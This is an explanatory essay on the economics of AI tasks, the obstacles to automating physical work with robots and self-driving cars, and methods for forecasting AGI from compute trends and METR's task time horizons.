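The reasoning model's tokens cost a fifth as much as the older model's, but the reasoning model writes ten times as many, so each attempt costs twice as much. It is still the cheapest choice overall because fewer attempts fail and people spend less time checking. The small model costs the most overall, despite having the lowest price per token.

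An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, so the amount it reads grows faster than the length of the task. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reads 110,000 tokens over a ten-step task and about 10 million over a hundred-step task, which is 92 times as much for a task ten times as long. Bills grow more slowly than this because suppliers charge much less for text that the system has stored from the previous step, and agents can replace old text with summaries. Longer tasks may still cancel out a fall in the price per token, and a firm's spending on AI can rise even as every price on its supplier's list falls.

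A task can get cheaper even when the price per token rises. In late 2025, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and $15 for its smaller Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported that Opus on a medium setting matched Sonnet's best score on a set of programming problems with 76% fewer output tokens. At those prices, Opus's output for the problems would have cost about 60% less than Sonnet's.

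## What holds back the automation of physical work?

Robots are a long way behind office software in automating work, even though many now run transformers on Nvidia chips, as chatbots do, and their models often begin with similar training on text and pictures from the web. This gap, which Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect, suggests that better chips and architectures are not enough on their own to automate a physical job. Most of the reasons for it have little to do with chip speed.

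### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence built for wheeled robots with two arms. It works like this:

1. Four cameras photograph the scene. The model converts each picture into tokens and adds others for the positions of the robot's joints.
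2. A transformer combines these tokens with the instruction, such as "put away the dishes", and writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps, using the images and the subtask, until they form a sequence of movements. This technique is a form of flow matching.
4. The sequence gives target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheels. That makes 18 or 19 numbers for each moment, with 50 moments a second.
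5. Simple controllers drive the motors towards the targets, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

Nothing else in the system plans a path or checks for collisions. The model learned most of this by imitating recordings of robots at work. About 400 hours of the recordings came from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including different robots and captioned pictures from the web.

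### Results in unfamiliar places

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials per task. The paper reports consistent success, but its score is roughly the share of steps completed. A robot that moved half the dishes would get about 50%, even though it had left the job unfinished.

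In a second, more encouraging experiment, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 places and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of places, and the version trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves. An unfamiliar home may therefore be a smaller obstacle than it once seemed, at least for tidying tasks like these.

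Unfamiliar instructions caused more failures. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested π0.5 on a real robot, with five trials on each of 12 tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when the instruction named the object, such as putting a doll in a basket. When the instruction described the doll as something a child sleeps with, it failed all five times. It also failed every time it had to find the biggest object or the odd one out. The paper's own system, Pigey, succeeded in all 60 trials, but the sample is small. A system that fails one time in twenty would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

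General-purpose models are starting to compete with models built for robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control robots on a benchmark called RoboDojo, without any pretrained motor skills. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time on average, about three percentage points more than the best public robot model. It did worse than that model on tasks requiring memory, precision or many steps, and it scored zero on one task where a specialised model scored 90%. Better general models seem to help with deciding what to do, but a 22.5% success rate is far too low to be useful in a workplace.

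These tests use early models in a field that changes quickly. π0.5 now has a successor, π0.7, the subject of an April 2026 paper cited in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026).

Success rates also don't measure how much help people give robots. Fernholz, in the *New York Times* article *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, writes that employees of the company 1X will remotely control its $20,000 home robot when it can't do a task alone. The article profiles Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, claims that makers of humanoid robots show videos of robots handling objects on their own but use remote control whenever they demonstrate object handling live.

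### The on-board limit

A robot that can't rely on a network has to carry its own computer, which usually has slower memory than a data-centre chip because it must save power. Take a model with 4 billion parameters of one byte each, on a computer with 270 GB/s of memory bandwidth. By the roofline rule, it can make at most

270 GB per second ÷ 4 GB per pass ≈ 67 passes per second.

Some models generate robot movements one token at a time, as a chatbot generates words. OpenVLA, for example, generates seven tokens for each movement, according to *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025). If each token takes one pass through the model, 67 passes a second allow fewer than ten movements a second, while π0.5's controllers are designed for 50.

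Robots get around this by predicting a batch of movements, or chunk, in each call to the model. While running the action expert, the chip spends most of its time reading parameters, so it can calculate 50 movements almost as quickly as one. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that increasing the chunk from 50 movements to 250 would lengthen the whole call by only 11% on a data-centre GPU. Increasing the number of adjustment steps from 10 to 50 would more than double the call's duration.

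The drawback is slower reactions. A chunk of 50 movements at 50 a second lasts one second. If a child reaches for the plate during that second, the robot continues with a plan based on pictures taken before the child moved, unless it discards the rest of the chunk and calls the model again.

Measurements on a current robot computer agree well with this arithmetic. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 models on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, which has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s. One of them, VLA-0, writes one token at a time and has 3.75 billion parameters of two bytes each. Reading them takes at least 27 milliseconds per token, and the measured time was about 30. VLA-0 needs 208 tokens for eight movements, and one call took 6.3 seconds. Across all the models that write one token at a time, a token took 20 to 52 milliseconds, which would allow about three to seven movements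 a second at seven tokens each.

π0.5, with 4.14 billion parameters, was much faster. A call took 318 milliseconds at first and 44 after Xu and colleagues had switched to more efficient software and stored parameters in four bits. At ten movements per call, that is more than 200 movements a second. Even without such optimisation, 10 of the 19 configurations they tested could produce the 20 movements a second that their benchmark required. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in speed on the Thor, because the number of sequential steps mattered much more.

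On-board memory is therefore a manageable problem for a model of about 4 billion parameters, but it would slow larger ones. Jiang and colleagues calculated upper limits for the Thor of 3.9 calls a second with 9.1 billion parameters and 2.1 with 16.7 billion. Nvidia's B100, a data-centre GPU, could reach 74 and 40. If bandwidth on robot computers doubled every 3.4 years, as it has on data-centre GPUs, it would take about 11 years before a model ten times larger could run at the same speed. Keeping a long visual memory also slows a model down. A model that referred back to its last 1,000 sets of images would make only 1.3 calls a second on the Thor.

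Many workplaces can avoid the limit by running the model on a nearby server. In the same calculations, even a gaming graphics card connected by Wi-Fi responded faster than the Thor. On-board computing was better only when the connection was poor, such as over an old mobile network or to a distant data centre.

### Limits that faster chips don't remove

Training data is probably the obstacle most specific to robots. The 400 hours of housework used to train π0.5 equal ten working weeks for one person, a tiny amount compared with the text available to language models. Some data from one type of robot can help train another. When Black and colleagues removed the data from other types of robot, π0.5 became significantly worse at household tasks. Faster chips would let a company train on more data, but somebody would still have to collect it.

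Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or whether an object is starting to slip, and nobody has a standard way to record touch as there is for words and images. Fernholz reports the counterargument that companies can add touch sensors or use measurements from remotely controlled robots, although this may cost too much. π0.5's tests with two-fingered grippers don't settle the question, because handling plates and laundry takes much less dexterity than tasks such as threading a cable behind a wall.

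Brooks sees little improvement in the hands of widely deployed robots over the past 40 years, except in suction grippers, which have become much better at picking goods out of jumbled piles. The soft cup adapts to an object's shape, so the software has less to control. Warehouses can also choose packaging that suits the cup. This advance in automation came largely from the plastic cup, so a forecaster who tracked only neural networks would have missed it.

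Reliability is another problem, because errors accumulate over a long job, as in LeCun's argument about language models. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step, it will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it needs a success rate of 99.5% per step. This calculation is too pessimistic for tidying clothes, since robots can often try again after a failed grasp, but it is more realistic for carrying glasses, which can break when dropped.

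Robots must also be safe when they fail. An industrial robot has a red button that cuts the power to its motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. Brooks says he wouldn't go within three feet of a humanoid robot. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International disagrees that humanoids are inherently unsafe, though he told Fernholz that they need clear guidelines and that remotely controlled robots in homes are "new territory".

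A robot's purchase price may matter less than the cost of the human help it needs. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts three years and works 2,000 hours a year (all the numbers in this example are invented except the purchase price). It then costs $3.33 an hour. A remote worker paid $20 an hour spends a quarter of that time controlling it, which adds $5. If the robot takes three times as long as a person, replacing an hour of human work costs $25. Halving the robot's price would reduce that to $20, but reducing remote control to 2% of the time would reduce it to about $11. Human attention costs more than the technology here, as with the insurer's claims under the cost condition.

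### Driving, from demonstration to service

Engineers have been trying to automate driving with AI for longer than any other physical job. Driving is also fairly simple mechanically. A car has few controls, runs on surfaces built for it and mostly has to avoid touching things.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that computers would replace truck drivers. A left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, depends on so many factors that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering all the rules. In March 2004, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best one covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile route. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the winner, from Stanford University, took just under seven hours.

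Within about a year, the second race made Levy and Murnane look badly wrong, but it took place in a desert with no oncoming traffic. Neural networks later removed much of the need to write down rules for driving, as they did for other nonroutine work, but automating ordinary city driving still took many more years.

The length of the delay depends on which demonstration and which service one chooses:

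| Demonstration | Year | Years until driverless rides for the public near Phoenix (2020) | Years until San Francisco's service opened to everyone (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst Dickmanns's self-driving van in Germany | 1987 | 33 | 37 |
| Five vehicles finish DARPA's desert race | 2005 | 15 | 19 |
| Google reveals its cars on public roads, with safety drivers | 2010 | 10 | 14 |
| A blind passenger rides alone in a Google car in Austin | 2015 | 5 | 9 |

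The last demonstration was the closest to the eventual product, but it came five years before a limited service and nine years before one open to everyone in a large, crowded city. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs both services. Home robots seem closer to where self-driving cars were in 2005 or 2010, because they can do real work in unfamiliar places but not unsupervised for paying customers. The analogy is limited, because a robot that drops a sock does much less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Companies may therefore be able to sell imperfect robots sooner.

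In the 2010s, executives often treated a good demonstration as nearly a finished service. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis the following year. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 such predictions from executives across the industry. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those came true.

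Part of the delay comes from having to prove that self-driving cars are safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Faster chips can run more simulations, but they don't shorten this road testing. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about injuries, but it comes from the company itself and covers too few miles to show whether the cars are deadlier than human drivers.

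By the end of 2025, Waymo ran driverless taxis in five large US metropolitan areas and planned to double that number in 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks expected Waymo to succeed but noted that it had stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox operated in small parts of two cities. By Brooks's account, Tesla still had people in its cars or following behind them. General Motors closed its Cruise service in 2024, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

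Even Waymo's cars need human help. Remote staff send guidance to cars that get stuck, and gig workers receive about $20 for a job such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that staff couldn't answer quickly enough, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Even if a fleet needs little help on an average day, that need can rise sharply when every car has the same problem.

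Brooks argues that self-driving services are not truly driverless if people still help run the cars. The number of cars one remote worker can look after is a better measure for predicting the effect on jobs. One worker for every two cars would save relatively little labour, while one for every fifty would save most of it. The companies don't publish how often staff step in. Brooks repeats a common belief that it happens every few miles, but this is too vague to show how much of the work Waymo has automated.

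### Brooks's predictions and the case for faster progress

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about robots and cars, and he has scored them every year since. Most predict that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. In scoring the 50-city prediction, he allows cars that rely on remote staff, although he originally meant cars that needed none.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
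|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in part of one major US city | 2032 | Waymo already offers something very similar |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks has scored this as correct in advance |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Also scored as correct in advance |
| Deployed robots that carry parcels from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | Also scored as correct in advance |
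| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open, and he hopes for them by 2040 |
| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 | Open, and Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration |

Brooks was wrong about the first of these. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, about eight years early, but he doesn't fully count it because of the remote staff and the restrictions on where the cars stop. He seems too generous to himself here, since his prediction was about a service, and passengers can now order a car that arrives without a driver. This is the only prediction in the table where large-scale automation has arrived, so it deserves more weight than the others.

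The 50-city prediction will probably hold, though not by a wide margin. If Waymo reaches ten cities by the end of 2026 and keeps doubling the number every year, it will pass 50 in the spring of 2029.

He was also too optimistic about conversational agents with long-term memory, which he expected to be in use by 2025. By his own strict standard, they are not. He didn't predict language models, although he expected a major new development in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research that was already published.

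"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than exact dates. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2060, so Brooks's record is good evidence that he can recognise hype, but weaker evidence about when robots will arrive. He also scores his own predictions, and he co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots rather than humanoids. In a newer, bolder forecast, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed humanoids will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

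Other roboticists expect faster progress. Chris Paxton, a researcher in AI and robotics, has publicly disagreed with Brooks's pessimism about humanoids. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Fernholz that general-purpose robots don't need human-level dexterity to be valuable. This is a strong argument, because a robot that can only move boxes could still replace a lot of labour. But Velagapudi has also said his company has been trying to work out how to build a humanoid that does useful work, so he doesn't think the problem is solved.

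Musk has predicted that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could do five times as much work a year as a person because it can operate around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so a robot that never stopped would work 4.9 times as many hours. To meet the prediction, Optimus would have to match a person's speed and almost never stop to charge, wait for help or be repaired. According to Brooks, today's humanoids run for minutes rather than hours on a battery and can't recharge themselves.

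Recent experiments provide the stronger argument for fast automation. After training on data from about a hundred places, π0.5 performed nearly as well in new homes as in familiar ones, and GPT-6 Astra matched specialised robot models without any robot training. If both trends continue, robots could quickly get better at understanding what a job requires. Warehouses and factories would probably benefit first, because they can standardise the objects, keep people at a distance and put a fast server nearby. Private homes offer none of these advantages, and a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to be in close contact with someone it could injure.

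## How do forecasters turn computing trends into a date for AGI?

Moravec wanted to know when a computer would be fast enough to run a humanlike mind. Most later forecasters have instead tried to work out when a company will be able to train one, which takes far more compute. They estimate how much training AGI would need, compare that with the largest training run so far, and calculate how long it would take to close the gap:

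years = log(required effective compute ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Physical compute grows because spending rises and hardware gets cheaper. The yearly growth factor for effective compute is the growth factor for physical compute multiplied by the growth factor for algorithmic efficiency.

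Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what outsiders estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, and that higher spending and better hardware together multiply this by 5 every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If efficiency grows only 1.3-fold, effective compute grows 6.5-fold.

| Required effective compute | Years if algorithms improve 3× a year | Years if they improve 1.3× a year |
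|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The second requirement is 100,000 times the first, but at the faster rate it takes only 4.3 years longer to meet. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 10 months at that rate and by 15 months at the slower one. An error in the growth rate is worse because it lengthens or shortens the entire wait.

Constant growth is a simplification. To reach 10³⁵ FLOP in 7.1 years, physical compute would have to grow about 86,000-fold, mostly through higher spending. In serious models, growth can slow as spending nears a ceiling, or speed up as AI begins to help with research. These models also need a figure for the compute AGI requires, which nobody can measure before AGI exists.

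### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate of the compute required is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to AGI, but it is defined by AI's effects rather than its abilities. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and for each one estimated the compute needed using 2020 algorithms.

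Three of the anchors imagine a neural network about the size of a brain. Cotra put the brain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly ten times Moravec's figure, and added another factor of ten because she thought the architectures of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. Judging by existing networks, a model that did 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then calculated

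training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

Larger models need more examples. The seconds per example are what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. In her short-horizon case, an example lasts about 32 seconds, and her result implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples:

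10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | How it sets the requirement | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
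| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. In that case, she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

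The lifetime anchor starts with a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do. She also reasoned that if a training run slightly larger than those of 2020 were enough, some company would probably have done one already. She therefore removed probability from the amounts of compute companies could already afford, which raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

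For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that each did about 10,000 FLOP/s, like a nematode worm. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The forecast also depends on how quickly companies can reach the required amount of compute. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's report, gives her main assumptions. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and she expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and spending to then double every two years until it approached 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of a large economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years.

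With these assumptions, we can roughly reproduce her calculation for the medium horizon, the anchor with the most weight. By 2025, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶, close to the outside estimate for Grok 4. If algorithms halved the requirement every two and a half years, they would be four times as efficient as in 2020, which brings effective compute to 1.6 × 10²⁷. After 2025, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year and reach the requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ in 19 years, around 2044. The ceiling on spending would delay this slightly.

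Cotra's full forecast was later, with a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Most of the delay comes from the long-horizon and evolution anchors and from the 10% chance that all the anchors were too low. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she summarised her original forecast as about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### What held up by 2026

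Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared the assumptions of Cotra and one of her successors, Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and hardware prices fairly accurately. Their larger error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch's figure was 3. Their smaller error was leaving out the growing length of training runs. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

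Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match one early network fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year. She lowered this rate for transformative AI because nobody had trained such a system yet, so researchers couldn't optimise for it directly as they can for a narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. The original 1.7 was already much too low, and her adjustment made the error worse. Alexander thinks it was too low because image recognition was a relatively easy problem by then, with less room for improvement than the most advanced AI.

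The medium-horizon calculation can show how much each correction matters. The 3.6 in the next table is Epoch's estimate for the growth of physical compute alone, and it matches the expected growth of effective compute only by coincidence.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute after 2025 | Date for 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5× a year | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year from 2020 | 5.6× | 2032 |
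| Physical compute grows 3.6× a year after 2025 | 4.7× | 2036 |
| Both changes | 10.8× | 2030 |

Alexander blames algorithmic progress for most of the error, and this arithmetic largely supports him, since correcting that input alone removes 12 of the 14 years. But correcting the growth of physical compute alone removes eight years. Cotra was right about the size of training runs up to 2025. She assumed their growth would then slow considerably, and it is too early to know whether it will.

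A factor of 3 a year for algorithms is also uncertain, because the estimates of algorithmic efficiency discussed earlier range from about 1.6 to 10. Cotra's figure was too low, but the correct one is not known.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a corrected date of 2030, which Alexander notes is close to what many people now expect. This agreement is weak evidence for the date, because people's expectations and the model's inputs reflect the same recent progress.

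Alexander's own sensitivity test in 2022 had not revealed the weakness. He changed the weights of the anchors and several other inputs, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had assumed faster progress in algorithms, slower progress in hardware and a spending ceiling ten times lower, so the changes partly cancelled out. Changing one input at a time would have been more informative.

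Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improved, instead of ranges that could change over time. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

### Do brain comparisons constrain the answer?

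Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, rejected the whole approach in December 2021. According to Alexander's review, he argued that nobody would predict AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, because brains and chips use electricity so differently. Yudkowsky thought they use calculations just as differently, and that people take comparisons of calculations seriously only because they know less about how a brain calculates than about how it uses energy. In his view, the compute AGI needs depends mostly on how much its builders understand, which can't be estimated from biology.

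He also tested the idea that better algorithms steadily halve the compute a task requires. At Cotra's rate, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which DeepMind built a decade later. He found this absurd, because new methods had made possible what the old ones could not do with any affordable amount of compute.

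Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was probably too late, because researchers look for the cheapest route to AGI and would have decades to find one she had not imagined. He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away; Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett analysed a collection of past forecasts and found a median of 25 years after excluding dates beyond 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary.

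Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended Cotra's report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report did not make. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption. He thought compute did have this kind of relationship with ability. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method, which is to set rough limits on the date.

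Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute deserves the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them discover better algorithms. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps it, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range. That would explain the Go example, and it fits the later finding that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. It would also mean that a single steady rate describes algorithmic progress poorly.

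Evidence from chess is mixed on whether hardware or software matters more. According to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware looks more important. But he added that the old programs could hardly have reached the standard of 2015 with any amount of compute, which makes software look more important.

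In 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra's method had held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Progress had come largely from bigger training runs, and no discovery had made effective compute useless as a measure. He still thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before 2050. Alexander also noted that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as averaging all six. He was unsure whether this was due to good design or luck.

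Critics replied that the balance between the extreme anchors was no defence, because averaging estimates reduces error when each contains some information about the answer. If nematodes have no bearing on how engineers will build AGI, including them can't improve the result, and Cotra's decision to include them should make people less confident in the rest of her method. The critics also saw reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because Cotra's training equation leaves out the compute that these models use at inference. Others objected that heavy use of inference soon becomes expensive, so it had brought a one-off gain of perhaps two years without changing the longer trend.

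Reasoning models seem to fall between the two descriptions, since they weakened the link between training compute and ability without replacing the transformer. Yudkowsky's record is hard to judge too, because he deliberately avoided giving a probability for each year. He was probably right about the direction of Cotra's error, but this doesn't show that he could have made a more accurate forecast.

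The importance of this dispute depends on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. At the 2.5-fold annual growth she assumes after 2025, crossing that range would take 33 years, so Yudkowsky's objection would undermine almost any date. At 15-fold growth, it would take only 11 years. If effective compute keeps growing that fast, it will soon pass most of the anchors, and the choice between them will matter much less than it did in 2020.

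### Davidson's model and GATE

In Cotra's forecast, AI has little effect on its own development before the final training run. Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, instead assumes that AI will gradually automate cognitive tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. Automating that research speeds up progress, which lets AI automate more tasks. According to Alexander, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

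Davidson therefore needed to estimate not only the requirement for AGI but also the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His central guess was about 10,000-fold. Without feedback, this gap would take 3.4 years to close at 15-fold annual growth and 4.9 years at 6.5-fold.

A simple rule gives some idea of the feedback. If AI takes over a share f of research tasks and people move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets

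1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as many people. That is 1.25 times as many when f is 20%, twice as many at 50% and ten times as many at 90%. The effect is small at first and becomes large only near the end. Research is unlikely to speed up by the full amount, because ten times as many people on a task rarely finish it ten times as fast, and experiments also need chips, which automation doesn't immediately supply.

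Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the rest of the economy, in three parts. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second uses the compute available for training and inference to calculate which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. The third calculates how automation affects output, some of which pays for more AI. The model adds a cost to sudden increases in investment because chip factories take time to build.

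The middle part replaces a single threshold for AGI with a gradual rise. In an invented example, AI can do none of the economy's tasks at 10²⁶ FLOP and all of them at 10³⁴, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 12.5 percentage points to the share it can do. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, that share would rise by about 15 points a year and reach 100% in 6.8 years. At 6.5-fold annual growth, it would rise by 10 points a year and take almost ten years. A forecaster could then say when machines will be able to do a tenth, half or all of the work.

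*GATE* is meant for comparing scenarios, so users choose the compute required for full automation, how well AI and human work substitute for each other, and whether workers displaced by AI move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption and, in the basic version, knows the future. Optional settings add uncertainty and allow for underinvestment in research. Real companies compete, make mistakes and run out of cash, so the basic version may well give dates that are too early for a given compute requirement.

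Epoch acknowledges several other simplifications. GATE leaves out the supply and quality of training data, and it treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that is the same at every scale, although the transformer's gains seem to depend on scale. It also doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks, which makes it a poor guide to robots, because in the model faster growth in compute would automate plumbing by the same rule as bookkeeping.

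### METR's time horizons

Compute measures what goes into AI, so another group of forecasters has turned to a measure of what comes out. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, finds out how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do two days of work.

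| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which reduced recent values by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

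The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January, METR put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure covers the fewest models, so a few unusually strong or weak ones can change it considerably. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

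Moravec's waiting-time formula also works with task length in place of computer speed. Task length was 16 hours in March 2026, so it must double 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours and seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 4.2 months | 14 months | 2.4 years |
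| 196 days | 22 months | 3.7 years |

All of these dates fall before 2030, so time horizons seem more precise than compute. But these are dates for reaching a certain score on tasks like METR's, and the date of AGI may be very different.

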